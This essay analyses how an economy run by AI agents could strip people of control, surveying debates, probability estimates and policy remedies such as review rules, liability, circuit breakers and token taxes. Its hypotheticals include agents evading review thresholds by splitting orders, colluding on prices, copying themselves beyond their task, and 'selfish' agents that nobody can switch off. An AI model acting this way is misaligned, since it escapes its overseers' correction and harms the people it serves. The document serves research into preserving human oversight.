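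In the discussion below the post, Christiano argued that faithful agents would keep the production web, Critch's hypothetical group of automated companies, working for its shareholders. If food or clean air became scarce, he said, the agents would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. Long before then, the automated chief executive would tell the board where events were heading and ask for help changing course.

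Critch answered that the board might already have told the agent not to stop for such conversations. Regular meetings keep the agent's decisions close to what the board wants but slow the company down, so the board cuts them to keep up with competitors. The agent warns that it will serve the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make agreement harder.

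Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If agents pass a task along a chain and each step preserves 99.99% of the owner's intentions, only 37% would be left after 10,000 steps. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, though a faithful agent would presumably try to.

Christiano sees an agent that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment. Critch accepts that the companies in the story are imperfectly aligned, so the two disagree partly about words. Their more important disagreement is about how much companies lose by serving human purposes. If they lose very little, faithful agents can compete and people can keep their share of the economy. If they lose a lot, owners will be under pressure to accept less faithful agents in exchange for speed.

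Christiano thinks people could spend some of their income on living well and lose very little influence. He imagined an economy that saves 99% of its income and a person who saves only 95%. He estimated that the person's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If both earn the same return, the loss is closer to a third, so the person would keep most of their influence despite spending five times as much of their income as everyone else.

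Critch expects the cost to be higher, especially early on, because a simple goal such as "produce more" is much easier to build into a deal than "protect what people value". Christiano replied that companies focused on production have no obvious advantage in cooperating with one another. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money, however much its agents valued production. Critch's story depends on such an advantage, but Critch doesn't show that it exists, so Christiano's argument is stronger on this point.

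Faithful agents might still not solve the problem of the 20 firms, each of which gained by dropping human review although all of them ended up worse off. A faithful agent would advise its own firm to drop review, but it would also explain that the whole industry was heading for a loss and propose an agreement. The firms already understood the danger, but they had no way to enforce an agreement. Agents could help by inspecting one another, but Davidson notes that one AI system may need another's code and training data to check whether it will keep a promise, and a rival country is unlikely to hand those over.

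Carl Shulman was more optimistic about governments. The United States, China and a few allies have most of the relevant economic and military power, so only a few leaders would have to agree. If honest AI advisers told them that they and everyone in their countries were about to die, they would have strong reason to act. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. In the same 2021 discussion, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century by giving up control of their technology.

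Shulman's argument works better for a disaster that would kill the leaders themselves than for one that would leave them rich and take power only from their successors or citizens. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Good advice would not prevent that choice, because the leader would already understand the bargain.

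People would also have to decide whom the agents should obey. Kulveit points out that a government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials could end up approving whatever it decided. Or it might obey the president personally, which could turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson answers that officials would foresee the first problem and change the AI's goals. He accepts that most people could lose their power even if AI is aligned, but guesses that an outcome in which everyone loses power, including leaders, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

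Intent alignment would therefore help the people whom agents obey much more than everyone else. It would make the full scenario, in which even owners and executives lose control, considerably less likely. But it would not by itself give a say to someone who owned no shares and whose government had stopped listening to voters.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but he argues that neither gives enough attention to feedback that could slow it down, such as people noticing what is happening to their societies, debating it and, in the case of some of them, organising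 to stop it.

Workers have attacked machines before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed them in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than they were, because many are highly skilled. Jedlička expects some people to form an "AI-resistance movement", while "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and profits depend on AI defend it. The conflict could begin before AI can run the economy, since people also react to what they expect, just as a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about to.

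He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over its companies. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be global and permanent, but a country that delegated more slowly could keep skills and institutions that others had lost, and its example might persuade them to change direction. Competition could instead push it to delegate faster, but Jedlička is right that this outcome needs an argument.

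The critique makes a smooth and universal slide into disempowerment much less believable, but it doesn't refute the argument that people lose influence when institutions stop needing them. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Several of the social forces he describes could also speed up delegation, including attachment to AI companions, a powerful group of loyalists, and early choices that become hard to undo. He doesn't estimate how strong any of these forces would be, so we can't tell from his paper whether, on balance, they would slow disempowerment or speed it up.

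People's ability to resist also depends on influence that AI might remove. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts and AI could not write good enough ones. A similar strike would be much weaker once the studios could manage without writers.

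## In what sense would the result be a catastrophe?

An economy outside human control could leave people rich and idle, without enough to eat, or somewhere in between. Four outcomes cover this range, and each depends on an extra assumption about what happens to people once AI agents run the economy.

| Outcome | What it means for people | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| **Comfortable dependence** | They can't run the economy without agents but can still change its goals | The agents keep working, and the institutions that direct them still answer to people |
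| **Relative disempowerment** | They live well but decide little | People lose their influence, while growth or redistribution keeps them prosperous |
| **Absolute disempowerment** | They can't afford enough land, energy or food | Others want the same resources, and neither property nor the state protects people's share |
| **Extinction or deliberate harm** | Agents harm them and nobody can stop it, or nobody survives | Agents have harmful goals and the power to pursue them, or deprivation reaches everyone |

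Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" from "absolute" disempowerment. In the relative kind, the economy grows quickly and people may share in the growth through investments or a basic income. Crime might fall and public services might improve, but most economic activity might no longer serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in such a world to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal in the states around them.

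People could become dependent, powerless or even destitute even if no AI system is hostile to them. A hospital that can't schedule operations without its AI agent depends on that agent, even if the agent always acts in the hospital's interest. Voters and shareholders can lose influence because institutions no longer need them. And an agent can outbid a family for a field without having any information about the family.

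### How people could become poor in a rich economy

Kulveit and colleagues describe two main ways a prosperous economy could leave people materially deprived. Agents could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities more expensive even as total output grew. The economy might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need because other activities had become more profitable, so food could be scarce even while entertainment was abundant.

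The catastrophe might take a long time to arrive. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that the average person would probably do well at first, as almost everything got cheaper. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that it runs short of something people also need.

Suppose a family spends 10% of its income on renting land, including the land that grows its food. Its income rises by 2% a year, but AI agents push up rents by 5% a year. After about 80 years, the family earns almost five times as much but needs all of it to rent the same amount of land.

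A family that owned the land would get richer instead. Prices alone can therefore ruin only people who own too little of whatever becomes scarce. Duvenaud thinks property might not protect owners forever. He imagined a family living contentedly on an acre of land until others in the economy came to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of artificial minds. But he admitted that he had no conclusive argument that people couldn't keep collecting a small rent indefinitely, and that keeping them alive might be very cheap.

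The argument about supply chains is weaker on its own. Companies will serve customers who pay more than it costs to serve them, even if those customers make up a tiny share of the economy. This is why people in small countries can buy insulin. Supply chains are more likely to disappear if competition for resources has already made goods for humans expensive to produce.

Whether everyone loses control also depends on who is bidding against ordinary people for land. If AI agents faithfully buy land for a few very rich owners, most people could be destitute while some humans remain in charge. Everyone loses control only if the agents buy land for purposes that no human chose.

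Kulveit and colleagues also count the loss of basic freedom as absolute disempowerment. Even if it kept everyone fed, a state that no longer needed its citizens might treat them as threats to manage, adopt laws that only AI systems could understand, and exclude people from its decisions as a security risk.

### From selfish agents to harm

The 2023 story has a more violent ending, in which nobody can switch off the selfish agents. People are too slow to offer these agents anything, so the agents have no more reason to cooperate with humans than humans have to cooperate with gorillas. They can do great damage without any malice toward people.

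An agent can be selfish in the story's broad sense, meaning that it expands AI's influence at people's expense, without threatening anyone's life. Selfishness leads to catastrophe only if the agents' goals also conflict with something people need.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* examines one possible source of conflict, the incentive to acquire resources. More money, energy or computing power gives an agent more options, which can't worsen the best result it can achieve if it gives up nothing to get them. But acquiring resources takes time and may provoke resistance, and a trained agent may not act on the incentive. Some resources may also be useless for its task. An agent that delivers parcels, for example, might benefit from more lorries but have no use for the world's farmland.

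Extinction is harder to explain than widespread harm. People live all over the world, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so a collapse of the global economy would not automatically kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible even without an attack, because the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent, and because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish, with farming alone using nearly half of all habitable land. They would still need to explain why no group could keep enough land to survive.

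### When is a loss of control permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as an outcome in its own right, separate from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. It represents effective human agency at time t as a number between 0 and 1:

H_agency(t)

A value of 0 means people have no meaningful influence, and 1 means they have strong influence. To score highly, people must be able in practice, usually through institutions, to set important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI systems operate. They don't have to supervise every decision.

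Nobody can yet measure this number. The definition also leaves open how to score a country in which a hundred people control everything.

Permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Q_agency is the probability that people avoid this outcome once a particular dangerous process has begun.

The two quantities can move separately. A country that lets agents run everything during a two-year emergency, but keeps trained staff and a tested plan for taking over again, has low H_agency for those two years but high Q_agency. Q_agency can also fall while H_agency stays high, if a country still makes most of its own decisions but its last independent experts are retiring and it is dismantling its backup systems.

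For gradual delegation, the analysis gives this chain:

AI takes over important decisions → people lose meaningful agency → realistic means of restoring it disappear → the loss becomes permanent

Each step from delegation to a permanent loss of control needs its own evidence. Firms and governments delegate many decisions and can still change the arrangement, so delegation alone is weak evidence that control has been lost. There is some evidence that people approve decisions they can't judge and lose skills they stop using, but none that a whole society has lost every means of recovery. Waiting can't prove that a loss is permanent, because a society that had failed to regain control for fifty years might still regain it later. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent therefore has to explain what makes recovery unrealistic.

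### Why a chain of probabilities can mislead

The autonomous economy scenario depends on four claims: delegation continues, the harm escapes notice, reversal becomes impossible, and the result is catastrophic. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance and multiplied them would get about 6%. Multiplying is valid only if each figure is the chance that a claim is true given that the earlier ones are true.

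Ignoring this condition can make the risk look too small. If firms keep delegating after effective review has ended, they have probably also lost many of the people who could notice harm or take the work back. The four chances might then be 50%, 80%, 80% and 50%, which multiply to 16%. But firms might also delegate that far only because the agents had proved reliable, which would make catastrophe less likely. With chances of 50%, 50%, 50% and 20%, the product is 2.5%.

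The estimate also depends on how many steps the story is divided into. People are often reluctant to call any step more than 90% likely. At 90% per step, a story told in three steps comes out at 73%, and the same story told in ten steps comes out at 35%, even though the evidence is the same.

An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out a route to the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the total risk in two:

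P(permanent loss) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss, given disaster) + P(permanent loss without disaster)

Here "permanent loss" includes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In an invented example, a worldwide AI disaster has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of leading to permanent loss, so the chance of permanent loss through disaster is 2%. If gradual delegation adds another 3%, the total is 5%, and someone who considered only disasters would miss more than half of the risk.

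Counting overlapping outcomes separately overstates the risk. Suppose that after a disaster there is a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three kinds of permanent loss. Multiplying these figures gives a 73% chance of avoiding all three, and so a 27% risk of at least one. But if the same disasters cause all three losses, that risk is only 10%.

A missing step can also make the risk look too large. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues from four premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two of them are that it is practically possible to build AI capable of this, and that incentives and poor coordination will lead someone to build it. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, would get 41% for the conclusion, while one who chose 60% would get 13%. Both figures would be too high if the argument left out a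 realistic way to avoid this outcome, such as people noticing the danger and repairing the damage in time.

### Published estimates

There is no well-founded estimate of the probability that an autonomous economy would end in catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no figure, and most existing estimates are for broader questions.

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises. The researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question had no deadline, and it did not distinguish extinction from disempowerment or a sudden takeover from a gradual one.

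The result depends heavily on who answers. Before a Harvard event, attendees who were asked a similar question gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and the question's wording and date also differed.

Wording alone can greatly change survey answers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), two ways of asking researchers when AI would be able to do people's work produced median answers more than 69 years apart. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the question about extinction and disempowerment.

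*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) came closer to separating the scenarios. It asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. In one, taken from the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people gradually lose control to systems that pursue measurable proxies. The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The 75 respondents rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Their answers don't indicate how likely an existential catastrophe is.

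An online poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, asked how likely disempowerment without mass loss of life would be if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. The median estimate was 15%, but only five to seven people answered. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was more systematic, but it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would exclude a prosperous world in which people had lost all control.

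Duvenaud personally estimated a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values. The estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks that in the most likely future, a faster AI takeover or a failure of alignment interrupts that process after it begins. He said the figure would fall to between 5% and 10% if he valued a future in which competing non-human successors flourished, so most of it depends on what he counts as a good future.

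### Is it a catastrophe if people live well?

People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Krook argues that losing autonomy is a harm no reward can make up for, even if an AI system makes better decisions and acts in people's interests. He compares the view that such benefits could justify the loss to American slaveholders' claim that slavery was justified because enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

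Douglass's answer is a good reason to distrust people in charge when they judge that those under them are content. It doesn't show that freedom always matters more than welfare, which Krook needs to show. Krook is also mainly concerned with individuals who let AI choose their jobs, partners and meals. In an autonomous economy, people might make all these choices themselves and still be unable to change what the economy produced or how it treated them. The case for self-government has to explain why the collective power to change these things matters even to someone whose own vote or purchase never made much difference. One answer is that people can use this power to correct mistakes, which no amount of private freedom allows them to do.

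Others judge the outcome by how well people live. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the poll's question on definitions did not consider disempowerment to be doom. One commenter argued that AI in control would probably still help end poverty, ageing and factory farming. On this view, a powerless but healthy population could be better off than today's, since billions of people now have little power or money.

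Concern for welfare can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if living standards never fell, people would lose enormous potential because they could no longer use resources for goals they chose. In another comment on the poll, someone counted a bloodless takeover as doom if AI prevented people from settling space, even if life on Earth rapidly improved. This argument gives great weight to people who might live in the distant future.

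Wiblin raised the possibility that AI systems could have experiences and preferences that matter, so that a future under their control might be good even if no human had wanted it. Duvenaud replied that people could keep control and still choose such a future later. This is a strong argument for delay, because a permanent loss of control could not be reversed. But it assumes that people would eventually choose well, and a critic could point out that humans, who are in control today, have not ended factory farming.

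Even someone who cares only about welfare has reason to worry, because harm could come later. One critic of the poll argued that people who are powerless and in the way "just end up dead", so comfortable disempowerment would not last. The poll's defenders answered that a powerful AI system would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity. Even a small risk could add up, though. If there were a 1% chance each decade that the arrangement became harmful to people, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be 63%. If that risk halved every century, the total would stay below 20% however long the arrangement lasted, but people without control could not make the risk fall.

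## What could keep such an economy under human control?

People could limit what firms delegate to AI agents, look harder for hidden harm, keep a way to work without agents, or protect human influence over an economy that agents mostly run. By December 2026, governments had applied few of these ideas to AI agents, and the most important law on human oversight of AI had been delayed.

### Requiring people to review decisions

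The most direct way to stop unchecked delegation is to make a person review important decisions. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act moves in this direction by requiring "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

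None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that companies still had no technical standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

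The July regulation also weakened a duty that matters for effective review. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help them learn.

Even in 2028, the oversight rules in the European Commission's *AI Act* won't cover most decisions in an autonomous economy. They apply to the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding whether someone can get a loan. The rules would cover an agent that a coat company used to choose its staff, but probably not its agents for purchasing, pricing and freight, because the Act is mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights.

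The Act also can't guarantee that review is effective. It requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this duty hard to enforce and argues that the Act does too little about the causes of the bias, such as a system's design and the setting in which people use it. Knowing about the bias doesn't give a manager more than 72 seconds to review each order. Under a stronger rule, inspectors could plant bad decisions among the real ones and require reviewers to catch a minimum share of them.

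No company could afford to have a person check every decision, so a general law would have to require checks only above a threshold, such as £50,000 per order. Companies could then split a large order into several small ones to avoid the check. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress had to make it a crime to split payments to avoid the report. An agent rewarded for speed might learn to split orders even if nobody told it to.

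The United States has no comparable federal law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, included only one enacted law, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### Making someone pay for an agent's mistakes

A government could instead make firms pay for the harm their agents do and let the firms decide how to prevent it. Courts already do this in simple cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

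Liability works badly when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company with £100,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only £1,000. It would not spend £20,000 on a review that removed the danger.

To solve this problem, Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring companies to have insurance or a financial guarantee before they use highly autonomous agents. If the company in the example had to insure against the full £50 million, its premium would be at least £500,000, and it would pay for the review to lower it. But the insurer would have to know how often such agents fail and whether the company was really reviewing their work. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard incident reports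 and records of what agents do. They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover harm to the whole economy.

Victims also need to know whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody accepts responsibility for the one that approved the connection.

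Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an agent's action to a person who may be liable. "Thick" identification picks out a group of AI systems that pursue the same goals, so that a court can punish the group itself, for instance by taking its money.

In a proposed A-corp, a company with AI managers and human owners, investigators could trace each digitally signed action to the owners. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the threat of a fine would give them a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it.

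Many businesses might prefer to deal with registered agents, because that would give them someone to sue. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle doesn't get to make that choice, and a money launderer may want an anonymous agent. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to register, and require businesses to check their registration, much as banks check their customers' identities. No such register exists, though Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that govern themselves through software.

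A-corps would have limited liability, so their owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage people to use A-corps, and note that courts can make owners pay more if they commit fraud or underfund the company. Without compulsory insurance, however, many A-corps could resemble the £100,000 company.

Another objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AI systems build up wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone has to receive the profits from automation, and that they might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They add that voters could tax A-corps, limit their size or keep them out of critical industries. This assumes that voters keep their power, which people worried about disempowerment doubt.

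### Finding harm sooner

A firm that discovers how its agents fail has little reason to tell its rivals, so they may repeat the mistake. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for knowledge that every firm could use, including libraries of known failures, industry records of how decisions turned out, and standard tests. Governments would also pay independent experts to look for faults in widely used systems.

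Aviation shows that sharing mistakes can work. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. But pilots know when they have nearly hit another plane, whereas a purchasing manager may not realize that her agent chose the wrong supplier.

The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, but it would not require one when a buyer pays 30% too much for a coat.

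Audit trails, which are detailed records of agents' actions, could help investigators find harm that nobody noticed at the time. A-corps would produce these records automatically. A digital signature proves which agent had permission to buy something, but not that the purchase was sensible. An investigator would need records from several companies to find pricing agents that had learned not to compete, and those companies would probably resist handing over their pricing methods.

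To detect a broader loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence. These are some of the economic and political ones, with reasons to interpret them carefully:

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital** | The economy needs people's work less | It doesn't show who directs the AI |
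| **Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI** | Executives are losing control | Firms may count a signature as a human decision |
| **Unsupervised spending by agents** | Agents control more money | An agent using its owner's card can look like a person |
| **Complexity of new laws** | Citizens can't follow the rules without AI | Laws were getting longer before AI |

Kulveit and colleagues would also track how much popular culture AI produces and whether elections still change policy. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for measuring how well an economy or a state serves people. Governments would need to decide in advance what levels of these measures should trigger action. Otherwise, they might keep delaying because each year's figures look only slightly worse than the last.

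### Keeping a way back

Since the Flash Crash, US stock exchanges have strengthened their circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading across the market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day. Trading paused for 15 minutes four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China began pausing stock trading after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day. Three days later, it closed less than half an hour after opening, and regulators dropped the system. Critics thought traders had rushed to sell before the next pause. AI agents could also rush to sell before a pause, and much faster than human traders.

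A circuit breaker for agents might pause their purchases if orders for a product suddenly rose tenfold. Individual firms can set spending limits, but nobody has built a circuit breaker for the whole economy. An exchange can stop all its trades because they pass through one place, but agents buy from thousands of websites. Payment networks or cloud companies would have to stop the purchases, while still letting through orders for food and medicine. Slow harm, such as the loss of skills, would never set off the circuit breaker.

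A pause is also of little use unless people can act during it. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers went to the substations and restored the power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

Regular drills could preserve that ability in services that come to depend on agents. If a company worked without agents on four of its 250 working days each year, and produced half as much on those days, it would lose 0.8% of its annual output. In the earlier model of a late withdrawal, an unprepared economy lost 52% of its output for three years. But a company that skipped the drills would avoid the 0.8% loss, so the drills would probably have to be compulsory.

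Since January 2025, EU banks have had to keep and test plans for leaving the technology companies they rely on for critical work. But a bank can meet this requirement by planning to switch to another supplier, which would not teach its staff to work without AI.

Catalini and colleagues would also have governments pay for "flight simulators for work", in which experts could practise handling emergencies, to maintain a reserve of people who could check or replace agents in a crisis. Governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence. However, a finance minister might be tempted to cut the reserve after ten years without a crisis.

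Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AI systems can own and which markets they can enter. Agents can't legally own anything today, and governments could keep it that way. But an agent can control assets without owning them. Arbel and colleagues think the owner of a successful A-corp might pay its AI manager a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Inspectors would have to distinguish this salary from an ordinary business expense.

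### Taxing AI and sharing its profits

If people can no longer earn much by working, taxes on AI could fund an income for them, which would preserve some of their influence as customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* favoured a tax on each automated task, but governments would find it hard to count those tasks. Tokens of text might be easier to tax, because AI companies already count them to bill their customers.

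*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage tax to that bill. With a 10% tax, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer used the model, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also receive money.

Companies could cheat by under-reporting tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the figures in up to three stages. It would first try to verify the number of tokens without access to the model's inner workings. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Only the last method would work today. A company that ran a downloaded model on its own computers could avoid the checks.

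The larger problem is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt tokens that businesses buy for their own operations, to avoid discouraging investment. A coat company that had replaced its buyers with agents would not pay the tax, even though a person chatting with an AI assistant would. The exemption may be good tax policy, but it removes most of the tax's effect on how much businesses delegate to agents.

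They also argue that a token tax would be steadier than a tax on computing. If a developer halved the computing needed for an answer, a computing tax would fall by half, while the number of tokens would stay the same. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall by half if the developer passed on its savings by halving the price.

In the US House of Representatives, Greg Casar has proposed a different version. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in September that his bill would tax AI companies on tokens or revenue. According to the official record of the U.S. Congress, the bill would also create a Work Protection Administration and has been referred to two House committees.

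In an interview that TaxProf Blog republished in part, Casar said the tax on tokens would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses. Many economists would rather tax profits, because a token tax discourages firms from using AI even where it is useful. Casar answered that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while a company's profits might have nothing to do with AI.

Governments would also have to define what they were taxing. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked how anyone would identify a single token or decide what counts as one robot.

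Public ownership could give people a claim on AI profits without anyone having to count tokens. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* describes a June 2026 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to transfer half the shares of certain AI companies to a public fund, which would make yearly payments to Americans. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in AI-related revenue, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. Alaska has paid its residents a similar yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982.

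Suppose the companies were worth $5 trillion and the fund paid out 3% of the value of its half each year. Each American would get about $220 a year. The payments would replace wages only if the companies became many times more valuable. The fund could also give the government half the votes in companies it was supposed to regulate. Citizens would influence those companies only as far as they could influence the government.

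A smaller step would be to stop subsidising AI. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes an August draft from Senator Ron Wyden that would end federal tax breaks for data centres. This would make AI slightly more expensive relative to human work, but would not give anyone a new source of influence.

### What could one country do alone?

A country could adopt many of these measures by itself, especially those that prepare it for a crisis. Measures that make its companies less competitive would be harder to adopt alone.

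| Measure | Could one country adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| **Required review** | Yes, but its exporters would compete with firms that skip review |
| **Liability and registration** | Mostly, though it might struggle to collect money from owners abroad |
| **Shared tests, reports and indicators** | Yes, and other countries could use the results |
| **Circuit breakers** | Yes, in its own markets, though some trade might move elsewhere |
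| **Drills and training** | Yes, at a modest cost |
| **Limits on AI ownership** | Partly, because agents might hold assets abroad |
| **Token tax** | Partly, because firms might move and other countries might retaliate |
| **Public ownership of AI companies** | Only if the companies are within its reach |

Retaliation is a real possibility. The United States threatened tariffs when European countries introduced taxes on digital services that fell largely on American companies. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than a single country could.

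Catalini and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to their markets only if they met common safety standards. Digital receipts could prove which model a company had used and what the model had done. Foreign developers would then have to make their services safer to reach the coalition's customers.

Such a border rule could keep out unsafe AI services more easily than goods from foreign companies run by unsafe agents. The coalition could extend the rule to goods, much as the EU charges for the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement. But how well people control a company is much harder to measure than a steel mill's emissions.

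Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces output, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries accept limits, the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies.

### What would control cost?

If human review reduced economic growth from 5% to 4% a year, people would be 17% poorer after twenty years than without the review, though still more than twice as rich as at the start. But slower growth might also delay medical treatments, and people could die as a result.

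Human review can even make decisions worse. Suppose agents make 100,000 decisions and get 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 80 of the mistakes but wrongly change 0.5% of the good decisions, which adds about 500 new mistakes and leaves about 520 bad decisions instead of 100. For agents this reliable, a law requiring a person to judge every decision would do harm unless the reviewers were very good.

Rules also tend to favour large companies. A £500,000 audit takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with sales of £1 billion, but 10% at one with sales of £5 million. The EU's July regulation extended some of the AI Act's relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Exemptions protect competition, but they could also restart the race to drop review. In the earlier example of 20 firms, two start-ups without reviewers were enough to make all the others drop theirs.

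AI agents could reduce many of these costs by helping people decide where to look. In the earlier sampling example, reviewers who checked 200 of 100,000 daily decisions at random found about two of the 1,000 bad ones. If an AI checker first flagged 2,000 decisions, including 900 of the bad ones, reviewers who checked 200 of the flagged decisions at random would find about 90 bad ones.

Agents could also help citizens keep up with institutions that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and work as fast as the institutions' agents. A delegate might read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell a voter which parts affected her, though she would need a way to check that it had left nothing out.

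People checking a company's agents have the same problem with the 100 bad decisions that the AI checker missed. If they spent 150 of their daily checks on flagged decisions and 50 on unflagged ones, they would find about 68 bad decisions a day instead of 90, but they would also find one that the checker had missed about once every twenty days. That could reveal a kind of mistake the checker didn't recognise, but only if the people could recognise it themselves.
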